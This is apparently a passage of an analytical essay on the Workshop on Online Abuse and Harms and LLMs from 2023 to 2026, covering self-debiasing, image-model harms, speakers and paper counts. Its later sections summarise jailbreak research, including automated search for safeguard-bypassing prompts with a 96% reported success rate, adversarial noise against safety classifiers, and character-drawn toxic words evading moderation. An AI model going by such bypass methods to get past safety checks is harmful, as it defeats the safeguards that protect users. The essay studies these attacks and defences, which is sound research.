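GPT-3.5 scored only 55.2% on this test, although it had generated the contexts. It recognised nearly all the offensive cases but also flagged about nine in ten of the harmless ones. Even the best of the trained models flagged slightly more than half of the harmless cases, which would be a serious problem for a moderator. Because Zhou and colleagues kept only remarks on which the annotators were unanimous, the test leaves out those on which they disagreed, the kind of case that the 2023 theme was about.

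Other Findings papers used generated text. In *Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully*, Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata (2023) used language models to write implicitly hateful messages that are hard for classifiers to detect. Retraining the classifiers on the hardest messages substantially improved them. Gosse Minnema and colleagues tried using GPT-3 and other models to rewrite Italian news about the killing of women, aiming to change how much blame readers assign to the perpetrator.

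### Can a model suppress its own toxic language?

Two Findings papers treated the model's output as the problem. One examined a method of debiasing, which in this literature includes reducing the toxic text that a model generates. The method comes from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, in which Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) used what a model had learned about toxic language to make it generate less of it.

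A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next word. Self-debiasing calculates these probabilities twice. The first calculation uses the ordinary prompt $x$. The second puts a sentence in front of it that encourages bad behaviour, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language:". For each word $w$, the method takes the difference

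$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{sentence} + x)$$

If a word becomes more probable after the sentence about rude language, $\Delta$ is negative, and the method treats the word as suspect. It multiplies the word's ordinary probability by

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.04 normally and 0.06 after the added sentence. Then $\Delta$ is −0.02, and with $\lambda = 100$ the factor is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, which cuts the insult's probability to about 0.005 before rescaling. With $\lambda = 10$ the factor is 0.82, so the insult hardly becomes less likely.

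The method describes the abuse to the model, rather than asking directly for text that does *not* contain a threat, because models of the time often didn't understand negation. Schick and colleagues could also penalise several kinds of abuse at once by using the lowest $\Delta$ that any of the descriptions gives.

They tested the method on GPT-2, a model from 2019, with 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic continuations. Perspective rated 61.1% of the continuations as toxic without the method, 45.7% with $\lambda = 10$ and 29.5% with $\lambda = 100$. The stronger setting made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Human raters confirmed the reduction in a check on 100 prompts, where the toxicity they found fell by half, from 39.0% to 19.7%. They found toxicity about half as often as Perspective did, or slightly more, so Perspective may have overstated the original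 problem.

A reduction in toxicity does not show that the method works for the reason its designers give. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, proposed three tests of this:

- **Specification polarity:** if the description of bad language is reversed, the output should become more toxic than it is without the method.
- **Specification importance:** a nonsensical or blank description should work less well than the real one.
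- **Domain transferability:** both results should also hold for ordinary prompts, not just for those chosen to provoke toxic text.

They applied the tests to self-debiasing on GPT-2 and to a method of their own on GPT-3. Theirs, Instructive Debiasing, simply puts an instruction to be positive, polite and so on in front of the prompt. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective flagged on the provocative prompts, averaged over six kinds of abuse:

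| Description used | Self-debiasing (GPT-2) | Instructive Debiasing (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Method switched off | 22.2% | 11.9% |
| Original | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| Reversed | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Nonsense | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| Blank | 19.0% | 10.5% |

Self-debiasing failed the polarity test. Toxicity should have risen when the method penalised descriptions such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", but it fell about three quarters as much as it did with the original descriptions. The description still made a difference, since nonsense reduced toxicity less. GPT-2 may have responded more to the description's subject, the tone of a text, than to whether that tone was good or bad. Morabito and colleagues write in their results that the method passed the transferability test, but they mark it as failed in their summary, as their definition requires.

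Instructive Debiasing passed all three tests on GPT-3 but failed the polarity test on GPT-2, so the contrast in the table may reflect the models more than the methods. Morabito and colleagues could not try self-debiasing on GPT-3 because OpenAI did not release the word probabilities the method needs. The pass on ordinary prompts is also weak evidence. GPT-3 produced so little toxic text there (0.06% on average) that the original instruction had almost nothing to reduce, and the nonsensical and blank instructions had slightly lower scores.

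Both teams relied on Perspective for their main measurements. Morabito and colleagues found that its scores for the same text changed after an update, which makes older results hard to reproduce. They also began testing ChatGPT, which kept refusing to continue the prompts. Counting toxic continuations doesn't distinguish a polite continuation from a refusal. Newer work measures more than toxicity in this narrow sense. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, for example, introduced HAVOC, a benchmark that tests LLMs for several kinds of harm.

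### Harmful images

In the other Findings paper on harmful output, *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) examined how three text-to-image models, DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, depict people who are not cisgender (who do not identify with the sex assigned to them at birth). They put different identity terms into ten templates, half neutral and half resembling commercial captions, such as a person "at a corporate event". Six annotators described 984 of the images.

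Nudity appeared in 12% of the images for "trans" terms and 14% of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for identities outside the Western categories of man and woman. Both rates were significantly higher than for plain terms such as "woman" or "man". Images for "two-spirit" were also the least photorealistic, and often showed people in an imitation of traditional clothing. Nudity also appeared in 8% of the images for "cisgender", so the models may have been reacting partly to the word "gender".

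The safety filters did not solve the problem. Stable Diffusion replaced some images with a black square, most often for prompts with "transgender", but it still produced pornographic ones. DALL·E 2 rejected some prompts for a smiling trans person stroking a dog but accepted the same prompt for a man or a woman. Ungless and colleagues suspect that the filter reacted to "stroking" next to a word like "trans". Such a filter can exclude a group from harmless pictures.

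Ungless and colleagues also surveyed 35 non-cisgender people who knew something about AI, and interviewed four of them. Most respondents expected the technology to cause harm, and on average they rated that harm as moderate. They worried more about misrepresentation, and its effect on how people think and behave, than about losing access to jobs or services. Nearly all lived in North America, Europe or Australia, 30 were white, and the interviews included no transgender women, so the answers leave out some of the people most at risk.

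The survey offered seven ways of handling identity terms. Respondents strongly disliked having a model ignore the terms, with or without a notice to the user. Warnings about offensive output were also unpopular overall, though some respondents found them acceptable. Training the models on more images of non-cisgender people was by far the most popular option, but some respondents feared that a labelled collection of such images could put people in danger. The interviewees wanted non-cisgender people to have a say at every stage of development, and some also looked forward to using the technology to picture themselves in ways that fitted their sense of who they were.

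## When did the harms of language models become the workshop's subject?

WOAH's organisers made harm from language models the special theme of the 2024 workshop, held in Mexico City on 20 June, a year after Toronto. *3rd Call for Papers for the 8th Workshop* (Calabrese, 2024) explained that they chose it because millions of people could now use highly capable LLMs, which without safeguards would follow malicious instructions and write toxic text, and because people with bad intentions could exploit even the safest models. The call went out on 11 March 2024, so the organisers had chosen the theme within about fifteen months of ChatGPT's release.

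The theme covered how to stop LLMs from following malicious instructions and producing toxic text. It also covered how to use LLMs against abuse, for example to improve moderation or to write personalised counterspeech (replies that argue against a hateful message). This meant that a paper using GPT-4 to find hate speech fitted the theme, as did work that people at the workshop were already doing.

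LLMs appeared only in the part of the call about the theme. The list of standing topics had grown from five to six since 2023, but the new topic was evaluation metrics, and none of the six mentioned language models.

All five organisers of 2023 stayed on, and Agostina Calabrese and Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco joined them, so the new theme did not come from new leadership. Plaza-del-Arco and Debora Nozza, one of the five, had written the 2023 paper on detecting hate speech by prompting. Some of the organisers had therefore worked with LLMs before the theme changed, but had used them to detect hate speech.

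A journal issue planned at about the same time suggests that the choice wasn't obvious. Its call for papers, from February 2024, listed LLMs only among the methods for studying abuse (Battistelli, Benamara and Patti, 2025, *Introduction to the Special Issue of the TAL Journal on Abusive Language*). The three accepted papers were about cyberbullying in role-playing chats by French teenagers, incel comments on Reddit and offensive German tweets. The issue received only five submissions, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

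### The speakers in Mexico City

The choice of speakers changed more sharply than the list of topics. Röttger, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*, list five:

- Alicia Parrish of Google
- Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models
- Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere, a developer of LLMs
- Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US government's standards institute
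- Lama Ahmad of OpenAI

Four of the five speakers in 2024 worked for companies that build or distribute AI models. In 2023, two of the six speakers worked for technology companies, and the line-up included a sociologist of annotation work and a co-author of *Data Feminism*. The organisers had promised speakers from "academia, industry and public policy" in the 2024 call, but none of the five is listed with a university.

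The programme doesn't list the talks' titles, so it is hard to know how much of the day was about harmful output. The closing panel, at least, was on the theme. People inside these companies know things about how models fail that outsiders can't easily find out. They also have a stake in how others describe those failures, and a panel with no university researcher was perhaps not the best place to challenge them.

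### Did the papers follow the theme?

The table below is a rough test based on the abstracts of the archival papers. A paper counts as using an LLM as a tool if its abstract mentions prompting or training one for work on abuse or other online harms, such as detecting them, preparing data or writing replies. A paper counts as a study of LLM harm if its subject is harmful output from a model, attempts to obtain such output, or defences against those attempts. A paper that meets both conditions counts only as a study of harm. BERT-type classifiers don't count as LLMs.

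| Edition | Archival papers | LLM as a tool | Borderline tool use | Harm by or through an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 24 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 38 | 16 | 2 | 4 |

Two papers from 2024 are borderline cases. One presents a dataset of hate speech in Hausa, and its ordinary trained classifier is described in the abstract as an LLM. The other used a diffusion language model, a less common kind, to create extra training data. The count misses any paper that used an LLM without mentioning it in the abstract, so the figures for tool use may be higher.

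Including the borderline cases, the share of papers that used an LLM as a tool rose from 11% in 2023 to 38% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The theme can't have been the main reason, because the share kept rising after the organisers changed the theme. More likely, researchers were starting to use LLMs routinely.

In 2024, when harm done by or through LLMs was half of the workshop's theme, one of the 24 archival papers was about it. In 2025, when the theme didn't mention language models, four of 38 were. The difference is too small to establish a trend, but the 2024 theme didn't bring in many papers on its first question. Researchers who work on model safety can publish at the large machine learning conferences, and many of them probably had no reason to think of a workshop on online abuse.

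### Using LLMs against abuse

The seven tool papers in *Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 2024)* (Chung, Talat and colleagues, 2024) applied LLMs to several tasks. Milena Pustet and colleagues used them to detect conspiracy theories in about 4,000 German Telegram messages from the COVID-19 pandemic. Given a definition of "conspiracy theory" but no labelled examples, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of about 0.8, roughly the same as a BERT-like classifier trained on labelled messages. In the prompting experiments of 2023, the best prompted model had still scored slightly below trained classifiers on average.

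Jan Fillies and Adrian Paschke tested GPT-4 on "algospeak", the altered spellings and code words that people use to get past automatic moderation. GPT-4 recovered the intended word or concept for 79.4% of the terms, and for 98.5% when it was also given an example sentence containing the term. Fillies and Paschke conclude that LLMs are the future of dealing with this kind of evasion. That seems too strong, because they took the terms from published research, so GPT-4's training data may well have included many of them, and moderators need a model that can recognise newly invented terms.

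Other teams used an LLM to help a classifier. Dong-Ho Lee and colleagues worked on covert toxicity, where the insult is only implied. They gave classifiers either background information from a web search or an LLM's interpretation of the text. Both improved detection on two datasets, but the interpretations helped more, especially when they covered features such as humour and irony. Ayushi Nirmal and colleagues had an LLM pick out the parts of a post that could justify calling it hateful, and trained a classifier on these so that people can see the basis for its decisions. The classifier remained accurate, which they describe as surprising.

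Only one archival paper was about counterspeech, which the organisers had named in the theme. Aashima Poudhar, Ioannis Konstas and Gavin Abercrombie labelled 1,000 pairs of hateful messages and replies with the strategy each reply used, and a prompted model recognised these strategies reasonably well. The aim was to help later systems write better replies. *The Sixth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* had already included a paper by Mana Ashida and Mamoru Komachi on generating counterspeech automatically, months before ChatGPT came out.

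### Protecting a model from its users

The only archival paper on LLM harm in 2024 was about jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer anyway. A common defence is a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks text for harmful content. In the paper, Jinhwa Kim, Ali Derakhshan and Ian Harris write that existing safety classifiers often fail when an attacker adds text that a computer has optimised to confuse them.

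Their own classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, is small enough to run with little computing power. They trained it to recognise harmful requests despite this kind of noise, using a new collection of dialogues called Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue. In tests on attacks it had not seen in training, it reduced the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, by up to 44.9%. That is the best case, so the usual reduction may be much smaller. An attacker who knows about the classifier can also design new attacks against it, and tests on existing attacks can't show how well it would resist them.

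Adversarial Prompt Shield has a lot in common with the workshop's older work. It is a text classifier trained on harmful and harmless examples, and its main difficulty is that people disguise what they write, as Fillies and Paschke also found with algospeak. Unlike a moderation filter, which protects a platform's readers from other users, a safety classifier stops a user from turning a model to harmful ends. Researchers at WOAH had years of experience with moderation, and much of it applies to safety classifiers. At the same edition, Daryna Dementieva and colleagues noted in their work on Ukrainian that toxicity detection is still needed for developing safe and fair language models.

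Two more presentations on model safety, both in the session of short talks by remote participants, were part of the programme but not the proceedings. Rajiv Movva, Pang Wei Koh and Emma Pierson compared LLMs' ratings of how safe a conversation is with those of human annotators. This took the 2023 theme in a new direction by treating the model as another annotator, whose ratings may differ from the rest. Jessica Quaye, Alicia Parrish and colleagues presented Adversarial Nibbler, a crowdsourcing procedure for finding harmful content in the output of text-to-image models. The study of image generators at the 2023 workshop had used a fixed set of templates, whereas crowdsourcing relies on many people to search for failures. Parrish also spoke about models as one of the day's invited speakers.

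Counting these two, three of the 32 papers in the 2024 programme that WOAH itself selected were about the safety of generative models, a small number for a workshop with this theme. None of the 25 papers that WOAH selected in 2023 was on this subject, although two of the Findings papers presented there were.

### What the submission figures can show

WOAH received 47 submissions in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Battistelli and colleagues cite these numbers as a sign that research on abusive language is well established. The numbers fit that explanation better than a rush of interest in LLMs. Submissions rose by only eight in 2023, when the deadline was about five months after ChatGPT's release, and by one in 2024, when it was more than fifteen months after.

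The totals don't show what the submissions were about. The number could have stayed level while LLM papers replaced others, and the growth in tool use among the accepted papers suggests that this happened to some extent. The organisers also accepted 59% of submissions in 2024, compared with 45% the year before, so the 2024 proceedings are a less selective sample. The host conference also affects the number of submissions, because people often submit to a workshop when they are already planning to travel. The 2023 edition took place at ACL's annual conference, and the 2024 edition at the usually smaller conference of its North American chapter.

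The large increase in submissions came in 2025, when WOAH returned to ACL's annual conference. In *The 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*, Calabrese, de Kock and colleagues (2025) report 72 archival and 15 non-archival submissions. The total of 87 was 55% higher than in 2024.

### Vienna, 2025

The ninth edition, held in Vienna on 1 August 2025, had the theme "Harms Beyond Hate Speech". In their call, the organisers asked for work on subjects such as child sexual abuse material, radicalisation, misinformation and platform policies. They also mentioned "technologically mediated inauthentic behavior", which could include accounts run by LLMs, but never named language models.

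The speakers were Kate Sim, who works on children's safety and privacy online, Cordelia Moore, an independent trauma counsellor, and Francesco Barbieri, who works at Meta. Inviting a counsellor was more like the first edition's choice of two speakers from outside research in 2017 than the panel of company and government experts in Mexico City. Neither of the two prizewinning papers was about LLMs. Dayei Oh used Marxist-feminist ethics to criticise moderation that enforces civility at the expense of marginalised people, and Mark Hill studied how football results affect the mood and language of Reddit forums.

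The four papers on LLM harm in *Proceedings of the 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* (2025) nevertheless covered a wider range of topics than the single paper of 2024. Berk Atil and colleagues prompted three small LLMs to produce several kinds of harmful content, including discrimination and invasion of privacy, and had people rank the results by harmfulness. The small models differed from one another. Three large LLMs then judged the same outputs, and their agreement with the human judges was only low to moderate. This weakens the case for replacing human safety raters with a model to save money. It is also a reason for caution about datasets labelled by an LLM, like the webpage collection of 2023, although ranking harmfulness is a different task from labelling a page as hateful.

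Chu Fei Luo and colleagues tested models for social bias, whereas most such testing had concentrated on whether models obey harmful instructions. One of their two methods organises stereotypes into a network of linked concepts and uses it to provoke biased answers. It increased bias in every model they tried, including those trained with safety guardrails. This suggests that a model that refuses dangerous requests can still be easily led into prejudiced answers, the kind of harm that WOAH's community knows best.

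The other two papers were about attack and defence. QGuard, by Taegyeong Lee and colleagues, prompts a model with a set of questions about a user's request and blocks the request if the answers suggest harm. It needs no extra training, it handles images as well as text, and a person can inspect the answers to see why it blocked something. Daniel Schwarz and colleagues automated the search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and they report a success rate of 96% across various models. They also used the prompts they found to train a moderation system, and report that its accuracy rose by 183.6%. This must be a relative gain, since accuracy can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. The large improvement therefore partly reflects a low starting accuracy, of at most about 35%.

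All five of these archival papers from 2024 and 2025 are about what a model does, or can be made to do, in tests. None of their abstracts describes measuring how much of the abuse people encounter online comes from LLMs. The 2024 organisers had asked about both the creation and dissemination of harmful content, but the archival papers barely addressed dissemination.

Meanwhile, the papers that used LLMs as tools had become more critical of them. Faeze Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested prompting in eight languages other than English and found that it did worse than trained classifiers on most real-world data but better on specially constructed tests. Miriam Schirmer and colleagues studied TikTok comments that objectify children and got their best overall results from RoBERTa, not GPT-4. Sergey Berezin and colleagues showed that toxic words drawn with text characters got past every moderation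 system they tested, including LLMs.

The most direct answers to the 2024 question about counterspeech also came in 2025, and they were discouraging. Mikel Ngueajio and colleagues found that replies by three LLMs were often long-winded and written for readers with a university education. Prompts that asked for emotional sensitivity made the replies more empathetic and easier to read, but concerns about safety and effectiveness remained. Mareike Lisker and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to answer conspiracy theories with strategies from psychological research. The answers were often generic or repetitive, and the models frequently made up facts, sources or figures. Answering a conspiracy theory with an invented source could easily do more harm than good, so an LLM used to counter harm can also cause it.

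The 2023 theme also continued under other names. In the 2025 proceedings, Leon Fröhling and colleagues gave LLMs descriptions of different people to imitate while labelling texts. This made the labels more varied, in ways that matched differences between human annotators. Sebastian Loftus and colleagues trained Llama 3 models to estimate what share of annotators would consider a term's meaning hateful. The models predicted the majority's view well but had trouble estimating the share.

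### The tenth edition

The organisers scheduled the tenth edition for 29 October 2026 at EMNLP, another large conference on language processing. The workshop's theme is "Ten Years of WOAH: Reflecting on Progress and New Frontiers". *Join Us in Organising the 11th Edition of the WOAH Workshop!* (Calabrese, 2026) gives Budapest as the conference's location. Zeerak Talat is the only organiser of the 2023 edition who is still on the committee.

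In the 2026 call, the organisers say that transformer models (the family that includes both BERT and today's LLMs), multimodal platforms and recommendation systems have made online harm worse. They list seven growing problems, including misinformation, radicalisation and privacy violations, and ending with "AI-mediated harms", which they do not define. They still do not mention language models in the six standing topics. LLM harm was the special theme for one year, and the organisers have since treated it as one problem among many.

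They also criticise the field, writing that research has often put detection ahead of intervention and has paid too little attention to the experience of the people affected. The 2025 papers support the first criticism. Of the 18 that used an LLM as a tool, including borderline cases, only three used it to intervene against harmful messages. Two used models to write counterspeech, and the third used them to rewrite toxic Italian comments in neutral language. The other fifteen used LLMs to detect, label or analyse text, or to prepare data for those tasks.
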